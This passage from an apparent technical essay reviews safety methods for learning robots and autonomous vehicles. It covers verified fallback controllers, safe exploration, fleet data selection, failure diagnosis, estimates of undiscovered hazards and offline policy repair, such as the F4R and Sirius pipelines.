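The designers set limits on the robot's state, such as how far its speed and body height may stray from the commanded values. Inside those limits they define a smaller region called the safety envelope. The student controls the robot within the envelope, and the teacher takes over when the robot leaves it. The teacher uses the latest sensor readings to update a simplified model of the robot's motion. It then computes a new control rule from that model in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds and steers the robot back towards a point inside the envelope, where the student resumes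 control. For each takeover, the system records the teacher's actions in the student's training data in place of the student's own, so that the student learns from them.

The first test was a simulated cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. The team gave it friction outside the range used in training and added random disturbances to its commands. From both starting positions shown, the cart and pole stayed within their limits from the first episode, and after about 15 episodes the teacher rarely had to intervene. When the team replaced the teacher with a conventional one whose model never changes, the cart and pole did not stay within their limits.

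The team then tested the method on a real quadruped, the Unitree A1. The student had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and now had to walk at 0.35. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, it could walk safely with the teacher switched off. In further tests with the teacher on, the robot stayed within its limits while people kicked and pushed it and dropped loads of about 1.8 kilograms on its back. Cao and colleagues present these tests as video demonstrations, which show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

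The paper describes the kicks and loads as unknown unknowns because the student had never experienced them, but the engineers had thought of them. The safety proof holds only if the gap between the teacher's simplified model and the real robot stays within a stated bound, and the sensors, mechanical parts and computers work. The teacher can therefore handle a surprise whose cause nobody has identified, as long as its effect on the motion is small enough. It protects only the quantities that have limits, so a quadruped that walks at the right speed and height counts as safe even if it steps on someone's hand.

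In *Real-DRL*, a successor to this system, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) accept that the bound may fail in conditions such as a snow squall. Their teacher estimates the gap while the robot moves and adds a correction when the gap grows too large. It can therefore handle a wider range of surprises, but motor commands can't create grip that the floor doesn't provide.

Near-accidents are rare, so a student that samples its past experience at random rarely trains on them. Mao and colleagues therefore store the teacher's rescues separately and use more of them in training when the robot is close to its limits.

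On a simulated course with rough ground and unexpected ice, four earlier methods each ended in a fall or a collision. The new system finished in 45.3 seconds. The teacher alone finished in 55.5 seconds and used about 23% more energy. On that course, learning made the robot faster and more efficient but wasn't necessary for safety. An operator who can accept a slower robot might do without the student.

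### Ruling out models one by one

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a list of models of the world, any of which might be correct. Each comes with a control rule and a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe if that model is correct. At every step, the robot may take only actions that are safe under all the models still on the list. It then deletes the models whose predictions didn't match what happened.

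Suppose a car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks along the pavement. In one model the pedestrian stays on the pavement, and in another they step into the road at the crossing. At first the car must allow for both, so it slows down. Once the pedestrian has walked past the crossing, the car can delete the second model and speed up. Each deletion leaves the car with fewer restrictions, and the proofs for the remaining models still hold.

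If several actions are safe under every model, the robot can also experiment by preferring one for which the models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that if such an action is available in every state, the robot will eventually eliminate all the wrong models. They tested the method in a simulated cruise control in which the car's acceleration differed from the commanded value by an unknown factor. The method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, whereas an earlier method based on a single model caused 204.

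The safety proof requires that the starting list include a correct model and that every state have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. A longer list is more likely to include a correct model, but the second condition is less likely to hold because the same action must be safe under more models.

If the correct model is missing, the robot may keep relying on a wrong one that fits the data so far. For example, a list of models for dry floors will pass every check until the robot first slips. That slip may contradict all of them and leave the list empty. The published algorithm would then allow every action, because it only requires an action to be safe under the remaining models. The proof assumes this never happens, but engineers who use the method on a real robot have to detect an empty list and trigger a fallback. An empty list is also useful, because it shows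 that the design left something out.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) has a similar limit. Its safety component adjusts as a robot discovers new obstacles, but only within a set of safety requirements that the designers wrote beforehand.

### Caution and information

A robot that retreats from every unfamiliar situation gathers little evidence about it. For example, a robot's foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the downward force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. Suppose the factory quadruped reacts to an alarm by walking so carefully that the sideways force never exceeds a tenth of the downward force. If no foot slips, the robot has learned only that the coefficient is at least 0.1. The floor could be oily, with a coefficient of 0.15, or dry, with one of 0.8, and a thousand more steps like these would not show which.

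To find out, the robot has to push harder. It could do so at little risk by lying down and pressing one foot sideways against the floor, since a slip can't make it fall. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives a general procedure for finding safe experiments. The robot tries only plans that remain safe, and end in a state known to be safe, under every model that still fits the data. If the true dynamics are among the models considered at the start, the robot stays safe while it learns, and after a finite number of rounds it can certify every plan that is truly safe by a chosen margin. But such a robot never finds out what happens when it falls, which its designers may need to know to make falls less harmful.

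When a robot retreats to a fallback, it is also hard to tell whether it needed to. Sinha and colleagues could rerun their simulation without the fallback, which showed that most of the aircraft that braked would otherwise have left the runway. The operator of a real robot sees only that it stopped, and replaying the event in simulation helps only if the simulator contains the hazard.

A research team can answer such questions by letting the robot fail. For example, it can spread oil on a laboratory floor, put down mats and let the quadruped slip fifty times. Each fall requires at most a repair, and the data benefit every later version. In this sense, Matni could accept losing a few robots.

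A car that experiments in traffic puts passengers and pedestrians at risk without their consent. Risks that look negligible on one trip add up across a fleet. If every trip included one experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would injure someone about every ten days. The operator should therefore move deliberate experiments to a closed track. The first encounter with an unforeseen hazard will still happen in traffic, so the car needs to collect as much data as it can while it retreats. Braking gently on a slippery road gives some information about grip, and the car can keep recording after it has stopped.

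### Learning on the robot or only offline

Adaptation on the robot is fast, whereas without it every robot in the fleet responds to the same hazard with the same policy until a new version arrives. Robots also differ, and a fleet-wide release can't adjust for one robot's worn foot or another's heavy load. A fixed design has to allow for the worst conditions its designers consider possible, which makes it needlessly cautious the rest of the time.

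Freezing the robot, on the other hand, means the version in use is the one engineers tested. If a thousand robots each learn from their own experience, the operator soon has a thousand policies, none of which has passed the release gate. Any of them may contain a safety regression, such as the shuffling gait that trips on stairs, and the monitors will be out of date, as they are after any policy change. Such a change can also increase the TV term in the guarantee for fallback-safe control by an amount nobody has measured.

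A verified teacher addresses some of these objections because it can override the student whatever the student has learned. It doesn't help with dangers outside its limits or surprises that break its assumptions, and an untested change of behaviour is most worrying in those cases.

As a middle course, a robot can adjust to its surroundings while the weights of its neural networks stay fixed, as Kumar and colleagues' quadruped did when it walked across an oily sheet. Engineers had decided beforehand how it would adjust, so they could test the whole response offline. The safe-set methods can work in a similar way if only a few physical estimates change, within stated limits.

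It seems right for a vehicle among people to update its estimates of grip, load and brake wear on the road, but to leave changes to its learned weights for offline testing. A research quadruped with a teacher and no bystanders can reasonably learn more freely. In both cases, the robot should save its current estimates and any weights it has changed with the record of each alarm. Otherwise, engineers who replay the event may be testing a different controller from the one that failed.

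## Choosing, diagnosing and counting field discoveries

Alarms, audits and bystanders' reports produce more recordings than engineers can study. Engineers have to choose which to keep, find out what went wrong in each, and use the findings to list hazards for the next design. They also need to estimate how much is still missing from that list.

### Choosing what to keep

*Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud* (2020) cites a report that test cars produce over 11 terabytes of data a day. A car that produced this much would need about ten days to upload one day's data at 100 megabits per second, so it would have to discard most of its data before any engineer saw it. People have time to label only a small part of the data that is uploaded.

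One option is to keep data from the moments when the model was least certain. These include many hard cases, but also noise, such as images taken facing a low sun. This method misses mistakes the model made confidently and collects many duplicates. UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024) describes the duplication in the related problem of sharing a few human supervisors among many robots, where choosing by uncertainty alone tends to pick robots in overlapping situations and yield redundant data.

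To avoid duplicates, the robot can choose for diversity, preferring recordings unlike those already in the collection. It would then keep its first recording of a snowy road over its hundredth of a sunny one. But the collection fills up with unusual but harmless recordings, and the choice depends on how the software measures similarity. If oily and dry concrete look the same in the camera images, the robot may discard a recording of an oil patch as a duplicate.

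Engineers can also choose discoveries by severity, keeping every fall, collision and emergency stop. This misses the harmless errors that contain most of the early evidence. Philip Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if luck prevented any harm. Someone therefore has to judge severity by what could have happened. At Waymo, a model does some of this judging. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's "Critic" has flagged poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles. Faults that the Critic can't recognise won't be collected.

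Random sampling mostly yields uneventful walking or driving, and a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including an event that happened once. But random sampling shows how common things are and can pick up hazards that no score detects.

Akcin, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a two-stage method in *Distributed Upload and Active Labeling for Resource-Constrained Fleet Learning*. Each robot chooses what to upload within its storage and bandwidth limits, and a central server chooses which uploads people should label. The method improved classification accuracy by up to 31.1% over earlier methods, and task completion by 13% in a test where a robot arm had to put a red cube in a green bowl. Deep Paper, a site that summarises research, gives the success rates as 95% for the new method, 82% for random selection and 34–37% for selection by uncertainty. The training data for that test came from simulation,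 so the most uncertain images may have shown simulator quirks that don't exist in reality.

*Fleet Active Learning* (Akcin, Unuvar and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 25.0% better classification accuracy when robots coordinate which data to select than when each robot chooses alone. But these are gains in average performance, which a selection method can achieve without ever picking the one recording of a near-fatal event.

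A sensible team would therefore keep every severe event, spend most of the remaining budget on diverse and uncertain ones, and reserve a fixed share for random samples. It should store the reason for each choice with the recording, because only the random samples can be used to estimate how often something happens.

### Choosing by the effect on the policy

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose training data by estimating how each human demonstration affects the robot's success. They first run the trained policy a few dozen times and score each run R = +1 for success or −1 for failure. Then they estimate, roughly,

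```
influence(demonstration) = average over runs of
    R × (how much the demonstration raised the
         probability of the actions taken in that run)
```

A demonstration scores badly if training on it made the robot's actions in failed runs more likely. The team approximates the term in brackets with an influence function, so it doesn't have to retrain the policy with each demonstration left out in turn.

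In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. It could slide the bin or pick it up and reposition it, and the training set had twice as many demonstrations of sliding. Agia and colleagues then changed how weight was distributed in the bin. The robot couldn't see this change, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the team used 25 runs to choose better training data, the new policy succeeded in 84–88% of trials. An existing method for scoring the quality of demonstrations gave lower scores to the pick-and-place ones because they varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin.

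The training set already contained a method that worked, so the team only had to give it more weight. The factory quadruped's designers cannot do the same, because none of their data shows how to walk on oil.

### The event record

Engineers can diagnose an event only from what the robot saved. For the factory quadruped, a useful record would include:

- sensor data and motor commands from well before the slip until well after it;
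- what each software component produced, such as detected objects, predicted movements and the chosen plan, with the monitor's scores;
- the software version, calibration, current estimates, and the condition of motors, brakes and battery;
- the task, and any exchange with a remote assistant, including what the assistant could see and how long the answer took;
- the outcome, any outside report, the reason for saving the record, and the distance or time since the last event.

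Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use images from before a failure to show what led up to it and images from after it to show the consequences. They also include the robot's action plan where they have it. Without the plan, a robot that chose the wrong cup may look the same as one that chose the right cup and missed it.

Exact timing and starting conditions matter because engineers often diagnose an event by replaying it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that always identified the faulty component in its benchmark. It once failed to find the exact faulty message, possibly because the replay didn't reproduce some of the vehicle's original motion.

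### Finding the faulty part

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. The same collision can have quite different causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Fault | What the record might show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The camera captured the cyclist but the software detected nobody | Better training images or another sensor |
| Prediction | The robot expected the cyclist to stop | Better data on how cyclists move |
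| Planning | The forecast was right but the path crossed it | A change to the planner |
| Specification | The robot obeyed its rules, which allowed it to pass too closely | A new rule |
| Hardware | The brake command came in time but the wheels slowed late | New brakes and an inspection schedule |
| Human assistance | A remote assistant told the robot the way was clear | Better displays, training or procedures |

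Engineers can find a faulty component by changing one thing in a simulated replay and looking for the component whose output changes. In one accident in *ROCAS* (2024), Baidu's Apollo driving software collided with a slow sedan moving about 1% below the threshold speed under which Apollo treats an obstacle as stationary. The method compared this run with one in which the sedan moved about a fifth faster, traced the fault to prediction, and proposed roughly halving the threshold.

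*ACAV* (2024) tests a tool that uses accident recordings to find faults in a driving system. Its developers put faults into a system, and the tool found about 96% of the prediction faults and 83% of the planning faults, with no false positives. Planning faults often set off two or three linked events, which makes the original one harder to pick out. The developers knew every fault in advance, though, and an unknown unknown may not fit any of the tool's categories.

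Other automatic methods start with an even shorter list of possible causes. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives an AI model six camera views and the planned path, and instructs it to attribute the collision to the foreground, the background or the weather. The model must choose one of these three even if the collision had another cause, such as brake failure.

Specification faults are easy to overlook because the robot did what its designers wanted. Foretellix (2025), which sells testing software for automated vehicles, calls them "spec bugs". Finding and fixing bugs until the machine obeys its specification, as in the usual account of testing, does not help if the specification is wrong.

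Koopman points out that human assistance can fail because the vehicle doesn't request it, or because the assistant misunderstands the scene, lacks the time or controls to act, or makes a mistake, as happened with a Waymo car in January 2026. More training for assistants won't fix a vehicle's failure to request help.

Some newer policies turn camera images directly into movements, with no separate list of detected objects or predictions to inspect. Engineers can still change the input and watch the output, but they can't see directly which stage went wrong. Koopman speculates that such end-to-end designs also make unwanted behavior harder to remove through training.

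### Sorting events into kinds

For redesign, two events are the same kind if one repair would prevent both. A slip on oil and a slip on wet tiles may both come from low grip, while a fall over a loose cable needs a different repair.

Gupta and colleagues sort failures automatically. One AI model explains each failure from a few selected images. Another groups the explanations several times under differently worded instructions, merges the results into one list of groups and assigns each failure to a group. Failures that fit no group become outliers, which may be the first examples of a new kind of failure.

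The explanations are the weak point. They agreed with those of human experts in 76% of 100 simulated kitchen failures and 57% of 30 failures on a real robot arm, as judged by a language model. The groups also have to be specific enough to act on. A more conventional method sorted most of the kitchen failures into "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures" and "Robot action errors", which give a designer little guidance on what to change.

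An explanation based on images may describe a slip on clear oil as "lost balance", and the slip may then be grouped with trips. People should therefore check every outlier and a random sample from each group.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

If the quadruped slips on oil at night, engineers may blame the darkness. They add dark images to the training set and the vision model improves, but the robot still slips on the next oil patch. If the leak has been mopped up and no robot slips for a month, they may even think they have solved the problem.

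Agia and colleagues deliberately created a similar problem. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the training data, horizontal pulls mostly appeared against a white background. The policy learned to associate white backgrounds with horizontal pulls, so it often pulled horizontally in front of white even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials.

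An existing method, which compares the scenes in successful and failed runs, appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book. A team acting on this result would discard demonstrations with a stacked book, although those are the ones that show the safe vertical pull. CUPID instead removed demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and the success rate rose to 84%.

Before retraining, engineers can test a diagnosis by changing only the suspected cause. If darkness made the quadruped slip, it should stop slipping when they turn on the lights. If it still slips in bright light but stops when they clean the floor, oil on the floor was the cause.

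A diagnosis can also be correct but too narrow. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 and another that mishandled a stopped school bus in 2025. They argue that Tesla fixed the fire-truck case but not the problem both cases share, public-service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They infer the repair from a lack of further reports, and the article they cite for the bus case describes a test with child-sized dummies. The cars also used different Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

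### Estimating what is still undiscovered

Suppose the team has sorted 1,000 events, and 12 of them are of a kind that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the probability that the next event is of a new kind at 12/1,000, or 1.2%. In general,

```
P(next event is of a new kind)  ≈  f₁ / n
```

where n is the number of events and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

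To see why, imagine shuffling the 1,000 events and looking at the last one. It is new compared with the other 999 only if its kind appears once in the whole log. Twelve events meet that condition, so the chance is 12 in 1,000.

The estimate is rough when f₁ is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses its expected squared error. For a long log, this is close to (f₁ + 2f₂)/n², where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 8, the typical error is √28/1,000, or about half a percentage point.

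The method assumes that events are independent and come from the same unchanging source. Fleets often violate both assumptions:

- If ten robots slip on one leak, the log contains ten slips on oil, although there was really one discovery. The team should count the leak once, or the estimate may be too low.
- Each release changes the source. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience.
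- Events that no monitor, audit or bystander noticed aren't in the log. A team that picks events for their novelty, on the other hand, will have too many that appear only once.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides events into kinds. Falls that would all count as one kind become new kinds if the team distinguishes them by the exact position of each foot. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They generalise the estimate to the share of use that occurs in situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. When they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity, that share rose, although the data were the same. With a still finer division of a second sensor dataset, about 95% of use occurred in situations with fewer than five examples.

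Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence of a general pattern. The evidence is weak, because coarser or finer categories would have given a different figure. A team should define its kinds of events before counting them, and should group together events that share a repair.

How much a 1.2% chance of a new event matters depends on what the event does. Pal and colleagues weight each situation by its risk. The Good-Turing estimate can be weighted in a similar way, by adding up the severity of the 12 one-off events instead of counting them. If one of the 12 injured someone, the estimated chance that the next event is both new and injures someone is 1 in 1,000, though an estimate based on one injury is very uncertain.

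The percentage of events that are new is a poor measure of progress. If engineers repair every known kind of event, all remaining events will be new and the percentage will rise to 100%, even though the robot is safer. They should track new kinds per million miles instead. If events occur once every 10,000 miles and 1.2% are new, the fleet encounters a new kind about every 830,000 miles.

### One hundred kinds or one hundred thousand

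Matni expects that enough rounds of the cycle will characterise even the unknown unknowns. Whether this is possible depends on how many kinds of hazard there are and how rare each one is. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* by comparing two imaginary worlds with the same accident rate. The version below uses smaller numbers, for a fleet that drives ten million miles.

| | 100 kinds, each once per million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once per billion miles |
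|---|---|---|
| Average distance between events | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Expected events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds discovered | Nearly always all 100 | About 995, or 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | About 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between events after repairing every kind seen | Practically unlimited | About 10,100 miles |

One round of perfect repairs removes nearly all the danger when there are 100 kinds of hazard. If there are 100,000, the same effort after the same number of accidents improves safety by 1%. Koopman calls a distribution like the second one heavy-tailed, because the many rare hazards together make up a large part of the risk.

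Unlike the accident rate, the Good-Turing estimate can distinguish these worlds. A log with 12 one-off events in 1,000 is much closer to the world with 100 kinds. Repairs should therefore make the next release much safer, but a team shouldn't assume from quick early gains that later releases will improve as much. Suppose the other 988 events come from common hazards, while the 12 come from a pool of 1,200 rare hazards that each occur once per billion miles. If the team repairs every hazard it has seen, the average distance between events rises from 10,000 to about 840,000 miles. Another ten million miles then reveal about 12 more rare hazards, and repairing those increases the distance by only about 1%. The fleet would have to drive about 700 million miles, with the team repairing each new hazard it finds, to halve the remaining event rate.

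Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In a later essay he writes more confidently that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many rare cases, because ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a driverless car may recognise people, poles and stop signs. If someone rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Twenty features that can each be present or absent allow over a million combinations, although most call for no special behaviour. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, also describes driving data as heavy-tailed, with each rare case appearing only a handful of times.

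How much the heavy tail matters in practice depends on the size of the fleet. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Driving that far would reveal all but about 12 of the 100,000 kinds in the table. But in Koopman's original example, each kind occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the same distance would reveal less than 9% of them. Both estimates assume that the cars save every event, someone recognises it, and neither the software nor the roads change in the meantime. An operator with fifty factory robots will never come close to such distances.

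### Whether a repair covers hazards nobody has met

The best reply to Koopman is that a learned system doesn't need to encounter every kind of event. If the 100,000 kinds are spread evenly across 100 underlying causes, each cause produces an event once per million miles. If repairing a cause also removes the kinds it would produce that nobody has seen, ten million miles are enough.

Chang and colleagues calculate how much this could save. Suppose there are M faulty scenarios, all equally common, and the fleet meets one at random in each round. A repair of a single scenario works with probability p_R. Alternatively, the scenarios fall into K equal groups, and a repair of a whole group works with probability p_P. The expected numbers of rounds until everything is repaired are

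```
one at a time:   (M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)
by group:        (K / p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)
```

The sums appear because the last few scenarios take longest to turn up. With 1,000 scenarios and a 50% success rate, repairing them one at a time takes about 15,000 rounds. With ten groups, repairing a whole group at a time takes about 117 rounds, even at a 25% success rate.

The calculation assumes that a successful group repair covers scenarios nobody has seen, which is the point in dispute. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears if failures don't form meaningful groups or if group repairs are far harder. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman grants that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but he doubts that this removes the need to handle surprises.

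A team can test whether its repairs generalise by leaving whole kinds of hazard out of training. If it has diagnosed 20 kinds, it can retrain the policy on 15, test it on the other five, and repeat this with different groups of five. For comparison, it trains another policy on the same amount of ordinary data. If the repairs generalise, the policy trained on hazards should fail less often than the comparison policy on the five kinds left out of its training. The test is more convincing if outsiders choose the five, since the designers may have grouped the hazards with their own repairs in mind.

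A second test is to count events in the field again after a round of repairs. In the world with 100,000 unrelated kinds, the repairs would reduce the events in ten million miles from 1,000 to about 990, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. If the number fell to 700 on the same routes, with the same monitors and the same definition of an event, the repairs would almost certainly have covered more than the kinds already seen.

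Published results are encouraging for easier forms of generalisation. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their experience of packaging phones. In 120 test trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and failures fell from 25 to 2. But the task was the same, so the result is little evidence of how robots would handle new kinds of hazard. The quadruped that kept walking on boric acid is somewhat better evidence, because the surface was more slippery than any in its training.

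Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π₀, a large general-purpose robot policy, on their demonstrations. It did better with the curated data, which suggests that its broad earlier training hadn't stopped it from picking up brittle methods such as sliding the bin. A team should assume that a repair covers only the kind of hazard that prompted it until the robot passes tests on hazards left out of the repair.

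## Redesigning offline from what was found

Robotics research on repairing learned policies is mostly about retraining, but retraining is rarely the quickest repair and can't fix every fault.

### Choosing a repair

The operator of the factory quadruped can narrow its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it should operate, for example by closing the aisle beside the leaking machine. This takes effect the same day and leaves the tested policy unchanged, but it works only if somebody can tell where the boundary lies. Unlike a ban on an aisle, a ban on oily floors does nothing if the robot can't recognise oil.

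Engineers can also add a rule, such as a speed limit near machines that contain oil. This makes sense when they can describe the safe behaviour using things the robot measures reliably. A rule is easy to inspect, but it applies wherever its condition holds, so a robot that has to slow down near every machine may no longer manage a ramp it used to take at speed.

Adding a sensor helps when the robot lacks the information it needs. If oily and dry concrete look the same until a foot slides, no amount of training will let the policy approach them differently. The robot must either walk cautiously on both or risk slipping on the oily one. A sensor that distinguishes the surfaces lets the robot adjust its walk to each, but the old recordings don't contain the sensor's signal, so the team has to collect new data.

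If the robot has the information but trained on too narrow a range of conditions, engineers can widen that range in the simulator and retrain. If the range already included the hazard and the policy failed anyway, they can retrain with more or better examples of the hazard.

The operator can combine these repairs by closing the aisle today, retraining over the following weeks, and reopening it once the new version passes the release gate. The temporary restriction also makes it less tempting to release the new version early.

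### Making the discovery a known unknown

To retrain the policy for oily floors, engineers first have to represent the oil in the simulator, and widening an existing range may not be enough. Suppose the simulator draws one friction coefficient for each floor, between 0.4 and 1.0. If engineers extend the range down to 0.1, the policy will train on floors that are slippery everywhere, but never on one where three feet grip and the fourth slides. The simulator needs patches, each with a position, a size and a friction coefficient. Engineers can then measure oily concrete in several places to set a range for each of these quantities.

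Next, engineers run the old policy, π_k, in the revised simulator. The simulated robot should now slip as the real one did in the field recording, but still walk normally on a dry floor. The second check is needed because a simulator that makes every floor too difficult would also reproduce the slip, but for the wrong reason. If both checks succeed, oil has become a known unknown, a quantity known only within a range, and engineers have to decide how the next policy should deal with it.

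### Best estimate, worst case or average

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the three ways of choosing a policy listed in Matni, Pappas and Recht's slides. One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path. At each step,

```
next x  =  a·x + u + random disturbance
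```

where u is the controller's correction. The true value of a is 1.05, so an uncorrected error grows by 5% at each step. The controller sets u = k·x, and errors die away if a + k lies between −1 and 1. The cost of each step is x² + 1,000u², which makes large corrections expensive.

Suppose the data give an estimate of 1.01 for a, only 4% below the true value of 1.05. The best controller for that estimate has k = −0.042. In the model, errors shrink by about 3% per step, because 1.01 − 0.042 = 0.968. On the real robot, 1.05 − 0.042 = 1.008, so errors grow until the robot leaves its path.

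Now suppose that every value of a from 0.92 to 1.10 is plausible. The table compares the controllers by their long-run average cost per step.

| Design | k | Cost if a is 1.05 | Cost if a is 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the estimate | −0.042 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Lowest worst-case cost | −0.195 | 145 | 216 |
| Lowest average cost over the range | −0.128 | 116 | 315 |
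| Best possible if a were known | varies | 112 | 216 |

At the true value of a, 1.05, the control cost of the averaged design (domain randomisation) is only 3% above that of the best possible controller, while the worst-case design's is 29% above. If a were 1.10, the averaged design would have a much higher cost than the worst-case design. Fujinami and colleagues analyse a milder worst-case design, which limits how far the cost can exceed the best possible. Its cost here would be about 119, so how cautious a worst-case design is depends on what its designers count as the worst case.

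They prove that, as data accumulate, the averaged design's cost approaches the best possible cost as fast as any method can, up to a constant factor. In simulations of a three-variable linear system and a pendulum, the averaged design also coped well with few data, but they have no proof of that advantage. They do have theoretical support for the worst-case design's advantage with few data.

The analysis assumes that the true system lies within the modelled range, so it doesn't cover a simulator without oil patches.

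Applying the result to robots also requires care because a fall in a typical robot simulation has a finite penalty. In the linear example, a controller that fails to keep errors in check over any part of the range has an infinite average cost, so minimizing the average rules it out. A finite penalty can be outweighed by gains elsewhere. If oil appears in 1% of training episodes, a policy may score better overall by walking faster on dry floors and falling on oil. Engineers should therefore check results for each part of the range separately, and increase a dangerous part's share of training episodes if the policy does poorly there.

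### F4R: from a failed run to a new policy

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, automate most of this work for a robot arm. They started with π₀.₅, a general-purpose robot policy, and fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, a cup on a coaster, one bowl on another, and a block in a drawer. The policy often failed when objects lay at angles outside those in the demonstrations. One round of F4R works as follows:

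1. **Diagnosis.** Software selects the moments when the camera images change most. An AI model, GPT-5.5, examines them in order, looks for the earliest visible cause of the failure, and names the objects and conditions involved.
2. **Reconstruction.** The arm scans the objects with its wrist camera. The system builds 3D models of them and places them in a simulated copy of the workspace, which a person has filmed once with a phone.
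3. **Check.** The old policy runs in the reconstruction. If it succeeds more than 70% of the time, the system repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction. After three rejections, it varies conditions broadly instead.
4. **Randomisation.** The system varies the conditions that the diagnosis identified, such as the drawer's angle, around their reconstructed values. It changes other conditions little or not at all.
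5. **Co-training.** Software adapts successful real runs to the new scenes and keeps the simulated runs that succeed, between 380 and 450 per task. The policy trains on these together with the original real demonstrations.
6. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy practises in 256 parallel simulations and receives a reward only for completing the task. An additional training term keeps it close to the real demonstrations.
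7. **Redeployment.** The new policy goes back onto the real arm, and its failures start the next round.

To test the diagnosis step, Yu and colleagues had people label the stage and cause of 80 failed runs. The system got both right in 69. A second attempt corrected five more, but in the field nobody would have labels showing which diagnoses to retry. The remaining six involved small shifts in camera position or changes in lighting. On a public set of robot failures, without any adaptation to those tasks, the best of several AI models identified the cause in only 65% of cases. The check in step 3 is therefore important, but its threshold is loose. The old policy succeeded in only about a quarter of real trials under the failure conditions, so a reconstruction in which it succeeds 70% of the time would pass despite being far too easy.

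Yu and colleagues then tested the policies on the real arm, with 20 trials per task in each setting. The table gives the average success rate across the four tasks, in per cent.

| Policy | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 62.5 | 26.25 |
| Trained on an hour of new human demonstrations | 91.25 | 71.25 |
| F4R with broad randomisation, no diagnosis | 87.5 | 77.5 |
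| F4R without co-training | 76.25 | 32.5 |
| F4R without reinforcement learning | 90 | 83.75 |
| F4R without real data | 85 | 86.25 |
| Full F4R | 93.75 | 90 |

Success under the failure conditions rose from 26.25% to 90%. The drawer task improved most, from 0 to 17 successes in 20 trials. Diagnosing failures added 12.5 percentage points over broad randomisation with the same amount of simulation, which supports concentrating training around known failures. Co-training mattered even more, because a policy that almost never succeeds earns almost no reward, so reinforcement learning alone had little to learn from.

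Removing the real data lowered the task completion rate by 8.75 percentage points under the original conditions but only 3.75 under the failure conditions. The simulated data were enough to repair most of the new failures. The larger drop is seven trials out of 80, so chance may explain part of it. All these figures measure task completion, not safety.

Yu and colleagues also ran three rounds on two of the tasks. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. The system diagnosed failures involving the order of the bowls, then their placement, then the lighting. Success at picking fruit rose from 40% to 100% in one round and stayed there. In a separate two-round test, success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after the first update, so a team that released every update automatically would have deployed a weaker version. Success rose to 90% after the second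 update.

F4R saves human effort, although each round still takes 10 to 14 hours of training. It has handled only tabletop tasks, mostly with rigid objects. It would help the factory team less, because it reconstructs what cameras can see and relies on estimates for friction, so somebody would still have to measure the oil.

### Learning from human takeovers

A team can avoid simulation altogether if a person can step in before a failure does harm. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, developed an influential version called Sirius. A person watches a robot arm and takes over when it is about to fail. The team then retrains the policy on the recordings, giving each recorded action the weight

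```
weight = share the team wants for this class of action
         / share the class has in the data
```

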